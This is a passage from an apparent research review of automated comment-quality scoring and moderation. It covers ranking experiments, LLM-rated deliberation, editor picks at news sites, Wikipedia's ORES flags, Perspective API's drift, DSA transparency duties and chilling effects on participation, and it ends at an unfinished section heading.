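Of the two Perspective rankings, only the one that also demoted toxic content had a significant effect on polarisation by itself. This is weak evidence that a site must demote bad content as well as promote good content, because the two rankings' effects weren't significantly different from each other. Combined, they reduced polarisation by 0.029 standard deviations, which isn't significant at the usual level. The ranking that demoted toxic content may also have done well by luck, since the team tested five algorithms. A standard correction for five tests would raise the p-value for its effect from about .014 to about .07.

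The slightly worse user experience came mainly from two of the other algorithms, one that added news and one that added posts challenging political stereotypes. Neither Perspective ranking made a significant difference. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that news about the other side may be a bit depressing, and acknowledges that the team had no real chance to try the algorithms on users first. Reordering what people already follow may be a gentler change than inserting posts from strangers.

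People with the Perspective rankings spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook, 12 fewer on Reddit and 19 more on X, out of roughly eight and a half minutes on all three. The team can't explain why X was different. The paper's headline figures for all five algorithms are nearly identical to these but don't fit the five separate results, which average only about 8 seconds for X. They therefore seem to describe mainly the two Perspective rankings. Either way, a platform that adopted such a ranking would probably lose very little of its users' time.

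Jigsaw part-funded the two Perspective arms, and the people who built them are among the paper's authors. A positive result was good publicity for Jigsaw's classifiers. The study had safeguards, though: a Berkeley academic led it, and the team registered its outcomes before the experiment began and reported that Uprank Bridging had no significant effect on its own.

The participants also weren't typical social media users. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and all of them did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. Only 3,739 completed the last survey, but people dropped out at similar rates whichever algorithm they had, so dropout shouldn't have biased the comparison much. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform changed its own ranking. Some of the team are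 now building open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose feeds like these, although they will need other classifiers once Perspective closes.

### Better discussion without scoring arguments

Some experiments try to improve contributions before people speak or post, and use a quality score only to check the results. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* reports one such experiment on Stanford University's platform for small-group video discussions. When a participant had been silent for three minutes, the software usually sent a message encouraging them to speak, but skipped some messages at random. People asked to speak within 30 seconds of just over 10% of the 27,899 messages sent, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped.

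Encouraging quiet people to speak did not seem to produce filler. GPT-4 rated the extra contributions about the same as the others, with differences of 0.03 to 0.07 on scales from 1 to 5, all in favour of the people who got a message. These averages could mislead if GPT-4 is inaccurate at rating the kind of thing quiet people say. The first message worked best, and by the fourth, people were no more likely to speak than if the software had sent nothing.

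Other researchers have used AI to help people think through their own position. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants, in which a language model asked people Socratic questions to draw out arguments for their views. In the first, on gun rules for people with mental illness, those with extreme positions became more moderate than people who had reflected in writing or had AI help with their emotions or grammar. In the second, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme views also became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of the effects remained a month later.

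The transcripts unexpectedly showed that people had moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments had improved. The researchers had apparently set out to improve the arguments, since *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), which appears to be the registration for the first experiment, describes the AI tools as ways to improve argument quality. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that encouraging humility may do more good than supplying better arguments.

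In a more recent experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who had a Socratic conversation with an AI went on to have better group discussions, as scored by a language model on the Discourse Quality Index. Reflecting without the AI made people less overconfident but didn't improve the discussion. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the index also rewards respect, so a group can score higher by listening better even if its members' reasons are no stronger.

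If the aim is to make people less extreme, a score for how well a comment supports its conclusion may measure the wrong thing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* suggests that even a 30-second exchange before posting might make commenters consider other views. That would be a milder version of asking writers to revise a comment, and wouldn't require a pass mark. But the experiment was on group discussions, where people had already agreed to take part, and someone about to post an angry comment might just close the window.

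### False rejections, dialect and adaptation

None of these experiments measured how many good comments the scoring pushed out of sight. The readers in Saltz and colleagues' study never saw the comments that each ranking left out. In the two Perspective arms of the social media experiment, the average item moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50, and nobody has reported how many of the items that moved down deserved a higher place. Some probably did, since the team had to remove the scores for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language after those scores flagged too many constructive posts.

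To count such mistakes, researchers would need people to rate a random sample of low-ranked comments without knowing their scores. This costs little compared with a trial. If about a tenth of the low-ranked comments were good, rating 300 would be enough to estimate the share to within three or four percentage points.

The experiments also provide no evidence about dialect. Stray and colleagues found the same reduction in polarisation among white participants and others, but these participants were reading the posts, so the comparison wouldn't have detected it if the ranking had pushed down every post in African American English. The closest thing to a test for bias against speakers or writers is a small check in the Stanford study, which compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human raters for 15 statements by men and 15 by women. On whether a statement gave supporting examples, GPT-4's ratings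 were harsher than the human ones by 0.77 points for men and 0.51 for women, and the researchers rightly say the sample is too small to rule out bias.

The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting gaming. On Facebook, each comment's position changed for only a small fraction of the people who saw it, so its writer had no reason to notice. Berry and Taylor designed the test this way so that both rankings would draw on the same supply of comments. The browser extension changed what its users saw but not how many other people saw their posts. In the German experiment, participants could see which comments got the green label and imitate them, but they had only ten days to do so and little to gain.

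Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform adopted a ranking like theirs, journalists and politicians would write more constructively to be seen. That is possible, but some would probably find that a few words of thanks and sympathy raise the score with less effort than a good argument. The team has kept but not yet analysed the 1.2 million posts and comments its participants wrote. Analysing them could show whether people who read more constructive posts went on to write more constructively, but not how writers behave when their own audience depends on a score.

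To study whether writers game the ranking, researchers would have to turn it on for everyone in a randomly chosen half of the forums and wait several months. They would also need people to rate a sample of comments from each month without seeing the scores. If the scores rose and the human ratings didn't, writers would have learned to raise their scores without improving their arguments.

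## What deployed systems show about who is heard

Live sites should be the best place to see whose comments a quality filter promotes and whose it demotes, because they run for years with whoever chooses to comment, while experiments last weeks or months and mostly rely on volunteers. However, hardly any site is publicly known to decide what readers see by scoring how well comments are argued. Most of the evidence comes from related systems, such as newspapers whose editors pick good comments by hand, or Wikipedia, where software flags suspect edits for volunteers to check.

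### The closest thing to a live argument score

The French company Logora provides debate sections for news publishers. Logora's *Argument quality score* describes how its software scores every reader's contribution from 0 to 100. A contribution must first pass moderation by AI and people, where anything below 50 fails. It can gain up to 20 points for citing sources that the publisher has approved. Upvotes and replies raise the score further, especially replies that score well. The score also rises if a journalist recommends, pins or quotes the contribution. The highest-scoring arguments on each side of a debate appear at the top.

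None of this directly measures whether the reasons support the conclusion. The first library comment, which mentions the council's visitor count, would earn source points only if it linked to an approved source. The parent who wrote about homework has no source to cite. Logora criticises ranking by upvotes because it rewards "volume over substance", yet upvotes are part of its own score. Comments near the top get more readers and therefore more upvotes, so a lucky start can keep a comment there.

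Ranking the two sides separately protects minorities. If 80 of 100 readers want the library open on Sundays, a comment objecting that staff would get time and a half competes only with other comments against opening. This is simpler than justified representation and needs no data on who approves what. But it works only when a question has two sides. Someone who wants the library to close on Tuesdays instead doesn't fit either side.

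Logora also plans to let readers whose scores stay above a threshold publish longer opinion pieces. A bias in the score would then affect a person across threads, not just one comment at a time. Logora's description has no figures on how often the score is wrong or for which users.

### Machine scores and human picks at the New York Times

The New York Times has employed full-time moderators to review all its comments since 2007, according to *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020). Between 2007 and 2013, before machine scoring, these moderators rejected 14.5% of comments, according to a study cited in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement* (Wang and Diakopoulos).

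Wang and Diakopoulos write that the Times has used Perspective scores since September 2016 to help its moderators review more comments. Besides toxicity, Perspective scored comments for incoherence, for being "unsubstantial" (mainly short), and for how likely the Times's own moderators were to reject them. This comes close to screening comments for quality, although the last score predicts one newsroom's decisions, whatever the reasons for them. Nobody seems to have published how many good comments these scores held back.

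More is known about the comments the Times promotes. Moderators give a "Times Pick" badge to those they find most interesting or thoughtful. Wang and Diakopoulos collected 13.2 million approved comments from December 2007 to October 2015, of which 2.5% were Picks. They trained a model to estimate the chance that a comment was a Pick and used this estimate as a quality score, which correlated at 0.58 with crowdworkers' ratings of 200 comments.

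Median comment quality rose only slightly after a commenter's first Pick, from 0.353 for the comment before it to 0.363 for the next one. A random comment from just after a first Pick scores higher than a random one from just before it about 52% of the time, and the gain had disappeared by the sixth comment. Commenters who wrote an equally good comment but got no Pick did slightly worse afterwards, so the badge may have encouraged people a little. A second Pick made no significant difference.

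Replies to Picks were also slightly better than replies to other comments, but the badge explains little of this. In Wang and Diakopoulos's statistical model, the badge was associated with a gain of 0.0016 points in reply quality, while the difference in quality between an average Pick and an average other comment was associated with a gain of about 0.007. The German experiment with AQuA found nearly the opposite, in that highlighting random comments seemed to work as well as highlighting good ones. The Times figures are only correlations, however, and careful writers may prefer to answer good comments.

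The Picks went disproportionately to regulars. Fewer than a tenth of commenters ever got one, and the median gap between comments was about one day for those who did and two weeks for those who didn't. This is partly because people who comment more often have more chances to be picked, and 55% of people commented only once. Wang and Diakopoulos suggest giving more Picks to people who have never had one, partly because newcomers who received one came back sooner.

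Picks also tend to be long. In an earlier study described by Kolhatkar and colleagues, they averaged 127 words, compared with 82 for other comments. The homework comment has 35 words. Kolhatkar and colleagues warn that a simple model of constructiveness will rely overwhelmingly on length, although they found that some neural networks largely avoid this. A site that trains a model on its editors' choices should check how much the model relies on length.

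All these figures cover only comments that moderators approved, so they can't show whether a Pick encouraged anyone to write more comments that were then rejected, or who wrote the one comment in seven that readers never saw.

### Software that learns whom editors like

Editors can't read every comment before choosing which to feature, so researchers have built software to suggest candidates. One team worked with NUjij, the comment platform of the Dutch news site NU.nl. In the discussions they studied, moderators featured about 4 of 267 comments in 2020 and about 4 of 1,384 in 2023. As a platform grows, each commenter's chance of being featured shrinks, and the software's shortlist matters more.

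The best version combined a comment's text with facts about its author and how other readers had responded. When it suggested three comments per article, moderators had featured 67% of them. A version that ignored the text did almost as well, at 64%. Versions that used only the text reached 18% at most, which was worse than the 22% from ranking authors by how often moderators had featured them before.

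The software's suggestions depended most on a comment's number of likes and its author's record of being featured. A newcomer with a good argument has no record and may have few likes, so the software is unlikely to suggest their comment. The researchers consider this bias partly intentional, because moderators see the same facts when they choose. They suggest showing moderators each author's record beside the suggestions so they can deliberately pick someone new.

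These results don't mean moderators ignore what a comment says. A long thread contains many good comments that nobody features, so the software was learning from similar texts with opposite labels. The like counts may also include likes received after moderators featured the comments, which would make the software look better than it would be in live use.

In an offline test, four NU.nl moderators chose from a mix of the software's suggestions and an equal number of random comments. About 64% of the comments they chose were suggestions. They also rejected 42% of the comments that the platform had featured in 2020. If moderators disagree this much with earlier decisions on their own site, software that copied those decisions perfectly would still make many choices they would now reject.

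Readers disagree with editors as well. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) studied 1.2 million comments on the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. In each of 1,511 discussions, it compared the comments editors pinned to the top with the same number of most-upvoted comments. It measured overlap as the number of comments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has five comments and four appear on both, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%.

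The average overlap was 59.5%. The true overlap is probably lower, because readers are more likely to see and upvote a comment that editors have pinned. An earlier study of the New York Times found an overlap of 17.2%.

Editors and readers both favoured positive comments and commenters with many followers. Editors had a stronger preference for long comments with a varied vocabulary, and readers for simple ones that stayed close to the article. A score trained on editors' choices would therefore promote different people from one trained on readers' votes, and neither group's preferences are obviously the right definition of a good argument.

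Editors also favoured early comments. A comment that arrived one standard deviation later, on the logarithmic scale Böwing and Gildersleve used, had about 70% lower odds of being pinned. People who work all day and comment in the evening may miss the chance altogether. Women are also underrepresented before any ranking starts, making up about 45% of Der Standard's online readers but only 20% of its active commenters.

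Böwing and Gildersleve also simulated 66 ways of ordering the comments and scored each from −1 (the worst possible order for a given quality) to 1 (the best), with 0 as random. For varied vocabulary in the first ten comments, pinning the editors' choices moved the score by about 0.1, while ranking by a simple model's prediction of upvotes moved it by about 0.4. Editors might debate which comments to pin without ever discussing the sorting rule, even though it can change the page far more.

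### Good comments that needed a moderator

Regulation Room was an American website where the public discussed federal agencies' proposed rules. Its moderators were trained to help people improve their comments, for instance by asking them to explain a point. To save moderators' time, a site might use a quality score to send them only the weakest comments. Falk, Jundi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Moderation of Deliberative Arguments*, tested whether the comments moderators had replied to were the weak ones.

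Four people rated the quality of 112 comments from 0 to 5 without knowing which had received a moderator's reply, and moderators had replied to strong comments as well as weak ones. Automatic scores for 1,098 comments also showed no significant difference between those with and without replies. Falk and colleagues trained a model to predict replies aimed at improving a comment. It gave higher probabilities to better-argued comments, but its balanced accuracy was only about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

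Moderators seem to have noticed interesting points and asked for more. In reply to the homework comment, a moderator might ask whether other families use the library for the same reason, and the answer could supply the general evidence the comment lacks. Other comments were well written and scored high but needed attention because they relied on hearsay or a conspiracy theory. A system that sent only low-scoring comments to moderators would miss both kinds.

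The study is small, and the four raters agreed only moderately (κ = 0.40). Helping people express themselves is also a different task from deciding what to publish. But the result is a warning for any site that plans to publish high-scoring comments without review by its moderators.

### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

The strongest causal evidence from a live system is indirect, because it concerns edits to encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia's ORES software estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. A tool called RCFilters uses that score to flag edits in colour on the list of recent changes, where volunteers look for edits to undo. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied the use of RCFilters in 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020.

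The researchers compared edits scoring just above and just below the tool's thresholds for flagging, a method economists call regression discontinuity design. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about the flag's effect, since flagged edits are worse on average. But if the threshold is 0.50, edits scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equally likely to be damaging, and only the second is flagged. If volunteers undo many more edits just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is probably the cause.

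TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold. In simplified form, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·d + τ·F + c·d·F,

where p is the probability that someone undoes the edit, d is the distance from the threshold, and F is 1 for flagged edits and 0 for others. The terms with b and c allow for the gradual rise in reversals as scores increase. What remains is τ, the sudden jump at the line. For the lowest flag, "maybe damaging", τ was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of reversal by about 3.4. In percentages, reversals rose from between 5 and 6% to about 17%.

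Volunteers also see whether an editor has an account and a user page, which most committed editors write early on. People without these are more often vandals, so volunteers may be too quick to suspect them. The table gives the estimated share of edits undone on either side of the threshold.

| Flag | Editor | Just below (no flag) | Just above (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
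| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Among unflagged edits with similar scores, volunteers were two to three times as likely to undo those by people without accounts as those by account holders. Flags narrowed this gap, from 18 percentage points to about 6 at the "likely damaging" level. The gap narrowed because flags exposed more edits by account holders, but people without accounts also had more edits undone when a flag appeared.

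By contrast, at the lowest threshold the flag widened the gap between editors with and without a user page from under 2 points to nearly 11. So the tool partly corrected volunteers' suspicion of people without accounts, but put account holders who looked new at a greater disadvantage. At the two higher thresholds, the researchers found no clear difference by user page. At the highest one, "very likely damaging", the flag had a slightly larger effect on people without accounts, but bots automatically undid edits at that level in some editions, so this result is weaker evidence about human judgement.

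TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked how often a third editor restored a reversed edit, to see whether the extra reversals were fair. For people without accounts, third editors restored 3.1% of reversed edits that scored just below the "likely damaging" line and 2.8% of those just above it. They interpret this drop as a sign that flags made reversals slightly fairer, but the third editor may have seen the same flag and deferred to it. The flags made no detectable difference for account holders without user pages.

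ORES was biased against editors without user pages and more strongly against people without accounts. Its flags nevertheless narrowed the disadvantage of people without accounts, although a test of the software alone would have suggested that the flags would hurt them most. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers' suspicion of people without accounts may have been even stronger than the software's bias, and that editors without user pages had faced less suspicion to begin with. A newspaper that uses scores to guide its moderators should therefore measure the final decisions for different groups of commenters, with and without the scores.

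The study also shows that a threshold can be arbitrary, since two edits with nearly the same score had very different chances of surviving if they fell on opposite sides of it. Many of the edits near the lowest threshold came from well-meaning newcomers, and having an edit reversed can drive newcomers away. TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer a tool like Huggle, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism so that volunteers review the worst first. A comment site could sort its moderation queue the same way instead of holding every comment below a fixed score.

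### When the scorer changes or stops working

Sites that used a fixed threshold with Perspective API couldn't rely on a score of 0.9 meaning the same thing from one month to the next. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version. Jigsaw announced updates in a discussion group but said it couldn't announce all of them there. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A newspaper with a fixed threshold could have become much more lenient, or in places stricter, without changing its settings.

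Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. At about six characters per word, including spaces, this limit would leave out roughly the last third of an average Times Pick.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that developers had used it both to label training data for new classifiers and to grade those classifiers. If Perspective wrongly labels a harmless sentence in African American English as toxic, a classifier trained on its labels learns the same mistake. If Perspective is then used for grading, the mistake is scored as correct, and a classifier that recognises the sentence as harmless is scored as wrong. The same could happen on a site that uses a language model to label comments for argument quality, trains a cheaper model on those labels, and uses the first model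 to check the second.

People outside Jigsaw could measure Perspective's biases but couldn't trace their causes, because the company hadn't documented who labelled the training data. One insult scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Jigsaw did publish some of its own failures, such as high toxicity scores for "I am a gay man", and ran a public competition to fix them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented and that closed competitors may be no better.

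A site that replaces Perspective with a general language model still has the problem. OpenAI, for example, offers its moderation model under a "latest" label and can change which model the label refers to. A site can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred old comments, rescoring them every week and checking whether the number that cross the threshold has changed. This would also show the effect of rewording a prompt.

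Some systems screen comments without scoring them. *Drupal AI Comment Moderation* (Joseph, 2026) describes tests of one such system in Drupal, free software for running websites. In the full setup, one AI rule could block a comment before the site saved it. Two other AI steps recorded a verdict and a reason, and a separate rule published the comment or held it for a person to review. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model, the system published clean comments, held suspect ones for review, and blocked a personal attack.

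About five weeks earlier, the testers had tried a blocking rule with an expired key for the AI service, and the rule refused even harmless comments. These were local tests, so no real commenters were affected. On a live site, a lapsed payment could have the same effect, and the staff might think it was a quiet day. Holding comments for review when the service fails would avoid losing them, as long as somebody is there to read them. Joseph also counted three calls to the model for every saved comment, so scoring can fail at more than one point.

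When Perspective closes, any site that still depends on it will see how its own software handles comments without a score. Staff can test this beforehand by switching off the connection for a few minutes and posting a polite comment.

### What a site must tell the writer

Commenters usually notice when a post disappears, but they may not notice when it drops to nine-hundredth place. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires services that store users' posts to give the writer reasons when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The Act explicitly counts demotion as a restriction. The service must explain the facts and the rule behind its decision, any use of automated tools, and how the writer can challenge the decision. Böwing and Gildersleve note that companies that break the Act risk fines of up to 6% of their annual global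 revenue.

Ordinary ranking by quality probably falls outside this duty, because a comment can score low without breaking any rule. But if the site's terms require people to give reasons for their views, and its software demotes a comment for giving none, the site is enforcing its terms and should explain itself to the writer. A site that makes its standard a formal rule may therefore have to explain more to commenters than one that applies the same standard only through its ranking.

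Article 27 requires online platforms to set out in their terms the main criteria they use to rank what people see, and why some criteria count more than others. They don't have to tell a writer how a particular comment scored. Small companies are exempt, and many newspapers may be too, because the Act's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that needn't make its publisher an online platform. A reader of such a newspaper could be entitled to an explanation for a deleted comment but not to know how the site ranks the comments it keeps.

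When platforms were rapidly handing moderation over to software early in the pandemic, Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, set out three conditions in the title of *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (2020). By July 2026 they had given up on the first. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), they recall their earlier demand for transparency and argue, in the second part, that accountability has to keep pace with the technology. That part opens with a leaked statistic about mistakes by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content.

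Quality rankings are harder to appeal than deletions because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. A site could show writers their score and the main reason for it, and let them ask a moderator to review it. This would also teach people how to game the score, but a parent whose comment about a cold flat got a low mark for "evidence" would at least know why it ranked low.

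## Whether automated judgement discourages people from taking part

A writer who learns that a comment scored low for "evidence" might add a source, or might stop commenting. Automated scoring has a chilling effect when it causes people who had something acceptable to say to stay silent or leave. No published study seems to have measured this effect for argument-quality scores, so the evidence comes from other kinds of moderation and from what people say they would do.

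### Counting comments that nobody wrote

Among people who have something acceptable to say about the library's Sunday closing, let p₀ be the share who try to post when the site has no gate, and p₁ the share who try when it has one. The chilling effect is p₀ − p₁. If 30 in 100 would try without the gate and 24 in 100 with it, the effect is 6 percentage points. False rejections don't count towards the effect because those writers did try to post, but a writer who gives up after one counts the next time they have something acceptable to say and don't try.

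Most sites can't calculate this, because their records of a comment begin when someone presses "post". A parent who considers commenting, but closes the page after reading that comments must be well argued, looks the same in those records as a reader who had nothing to say. A fall in the number of comments isn't conclusive either. Suppose the newspaper's library threads drew 100 comments a week before it turned on a gate, and people now submit 80.

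| | Good comments | Poor comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| After, if it deterred people who post poor comments | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| After, if it deterred people who post good comments | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The total is the same whether the gate works as intended or silences 20 good comments. People may also keep posting but write more cautiously, which wouldn't change the total. For example, the parent might leave out the cold flat and write that "Sunday opening benefits many families". This general sentence could score higher on the Discourse Quality Index than the story it replaced, so the site's average might rise while readers learned less.

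Other changes can also make a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit was giving more communities its AI-powered Rules Hub while restricting access for people who don't log in, and either change could reduce posting.

### Newcomers on Wikipedia

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether the site's defences against bad edits were partly to blame. To separate desirable newcomers from vandals, they and some Wikipedia volunteers read the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. Newcomers counted as desirable if their edits were valuable or at least well meant.

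The share of newcomers who were desirable stayed fairly steady from 2006. But the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share who were still editing two months after starting fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it didn't recover. Each of these percentages seems to be based on only about 80 people.

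The extra reversals can explain only part of this fall. Even if every desirable newcomer whose edit was undone had left, the rise in reversals would have lowered the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%, a drop less than a quarter the size of the actual one. This rough calculation leaves out newcomers whose new articles Wikipedia deleted, and any who left because of the site's growing body of rules.

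Among desirable newcomers, those who had an edit undone had 39% lower odds of staying. If someone had used an automated tool to undo it, the odds were a further 88% lower, but the 95% interval runs from 3% to 99%, so the tools' extra effect could be very small or very large. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the further reduction was 49%, with a much narrower interval. However, that sample includes vandals, whose departure is not a loss.

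Automated tools might discourage people more than human judgement does, partly because people who question a tool-assisted decision rarely get a reply. When Wikipedia newcomers questioned the reversal of an edit on an article's discussion page, editors who had reversed it by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors using Huggle's sorted queue replied 7% of the time on average. Bots never replied to the 918 newcomers who tried to discuss a reversal with one. In the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*, Halfaker calls this an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

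TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that automated flags can make moderators' decisions fairer to some groups. But even a fair reversal may discourage newcomers if nobody talks to them about it. The researchers' review of earlier work found that newcomers are especially likely to leave after a sanction if moderators don't explain it clearly.

These results are correlations, and people whose first edits went badly may have been less likely to stay anyway. The edits were judged for suspected damage to an article, not for the quality of their argument, and a person usually made the final decision. An edit also often takes more work than a comment, so having one removed may hurt more.

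### Removing comments on Reddit and Facebook

Under ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, quoted in *Thread With Caution* (2022), moderators will remove a rude comment "even if the rest of it is solid". They would have removed the hanging-baskets comment, despite its two good reasons, if its writer had called another user an idiot.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used the unpredictable delay before moderators act to study how removal affects people on the forum. Someone who keeps posting during the delay has broken a rule but hasn't yet faced the consequences, which helps separate the effect of the removal from the effect of a bad mood that day. People broke the rules less often after a removal. Human moderators removed the comments for breaking rules, so the study is evidence that removal deters bad comments, but it provides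 little evidence about whether people also post fewer good ones.

Facebook used a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement, and automatically hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared comments just above and just below each threshold, using 412 million comments that American adults made in summer 2022. After a deletion, people broke the rules less and posted less. Over the four weeks studied, the fall in rule-breaking lasted, but people gradually returned to posting about as often as before. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either rule-breaking or posting.

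Perhaps hiding comments had no effect because the writers didn't know about it. Facebook sent a warning when it deleted a comment, but seems to have hidden comments without telling anyone. A site that quietly ranks comments lower may therefore discourage few people at first. It could discourage more once people learn that it scores comments, or if they notice that nobody replies to them any more.

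Deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people in the same thread when it had 20 comments or fewer. But the study measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase threats carefully enough to avoid removal would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. And people whose comments came close to Facebook's threshold for violent content may react differently to a deletion than someone who has just explained why the library matters to their son.

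### Guidance before posting

Reddit's Post Guidance checks a post while someone is still writing it. Moderators set text-matching rules, such as requiring a title to end with a question mark, and the software shows a message or blocks the post until it complies. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) turned it on for a random half of 97,616 people who opened the posting form in 33 communities in summer 2023. Unusually, they could count posts that people started but never sent.

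| Posts per 1,000 people over four weeks | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,751 | 1,651 |
| Submitted | 1,096 | 953 |
| Submitted and not removed | 477 | 502 |

People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that were not removed rose by 5 to 6%. Guidance seems mainly to have prevented posts that Reddit would have removed, and to have helped some writers fix theirs, so the fall in submissions is not by itself evidence that it silenced people. People with guidance also started fewer posts, but this may be harmless too, since someone whose post is removed may have to start again.

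However, the 25 extra surviving posts are a net figure. Guidance might have rescued 60 posts and discouraged 35 good ones. Someone would have to read the abandoned drafts to find out, but the published results give only their number.

Newcomers responded to guidance much as other people did, though Wikipedia's experience suggested they might not. Over half the participants hadn't visited the community in the previous 90 days, and the effect on them didn't differ significantly from the effect on the rest on any of 13 measures. Overall, people given guidance were active on 1.4% fewer days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

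Among people who submitted a post, those with guidance were active on 14% more days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that guidance encourages people who succeed in posting and discourages those who don't. Guidance may instead have put off less committed people before they submitted anything, so those who remained were keener to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may be biased.

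"Give better reasons" is much harder to act on than a request to add a question mark to a title, and the writer may not agree that the reasons were bad. *Norm violations in online discourse* found that users gave fairly consistent answers about removing uncivil comments, but disagreed widely about comments that broke norms of knowledge and reasoning. In research that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people were more likely to post again after a removal if they thought it was fair. If both findings hold for quality gates, rejecting comments for weak reasoning would discourage more people than rejecting them for rudeness, because more people would think the rejection was unfair.

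### What people say they would do

Some people may stay away because they don't want software to judge them, however accurate it is. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment that tested this on 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running an online discussion, chosen at random from twelve. The survey randomly attributed three to AI and three to human moderators, and asked how interested the person would be in taking part.

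On a scale from 1 to 7, interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34), or about 0.15 standard deviations. The share of answers above the midpoint fell from 47.4% to 40.0%. People also expected a worse discussion, and rated the AI versions 0.29 points lower on an index that covered fairness, trust and whether people like them would be heard.

The tasks closest to a quality gate were highlighting key arguments, flagging disruptive behaviour, and analysing tone and "authenticity". People were especially reluctant to have AI process information and arguments, a group of tasks that includes highlighting. They rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking. None of the descriptions mentioned scoring or withholding people's comments, so a real gate might meet more resistance.

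The size of the drop in interest depended on what people thought of AI. The gap between the AI and human versions was about 0.47 points for people whose worry about AI's risks to society was one standard deviation above average, and 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. The gap was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or believed it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. People's views on technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide", in which people who distrust AI drop out of public discussion. In this survey, income and education didn't predict willingness to take part, so the people who drop out because of AI could be different from those who usually stay away.

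Of the survey respondents with little or no interest in at least one AI version, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI when asked why, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted these answers into categories.

Nobody in the experiment turned down a real discussion, and there are reasons to think the survey overstates how much automated judgement would discourage people. Everyone saw both AI and human versions, which draws attention to a difference that a newspaper's readers might never notice. Participants also lost nothing by declining an imaginary discussion, whereas someone angry about the library has a reason to put up with automated judgement they dislike. Income and working hours didn't reduce interest as expected, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect this is because nobody had to give up any time.

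Experience may also soften people's views of AI-run discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch mention earlier research in which participants sometimes preferred its results to those of human-run discussion. But they point out that such studies pay or require people to take part, and so leave out anyone the mention of AI would have put off. The German experiment with AQuA's highlights has the same limitation.

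On the other hand, the survey could understate the effect on people who have had a good comment rejected. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that talked to people who had posted toxic comments, suggests how irritating automated correction can be. Several participants found the bots condescending, and one accused the bot of "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech". Another thought AI moderation was the only kind that could work, provided a human handled appeals. They all said this to a bot they could have ignored, so their complaints don't show that automated judgement makes people leave.

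### Bad faith and second chances

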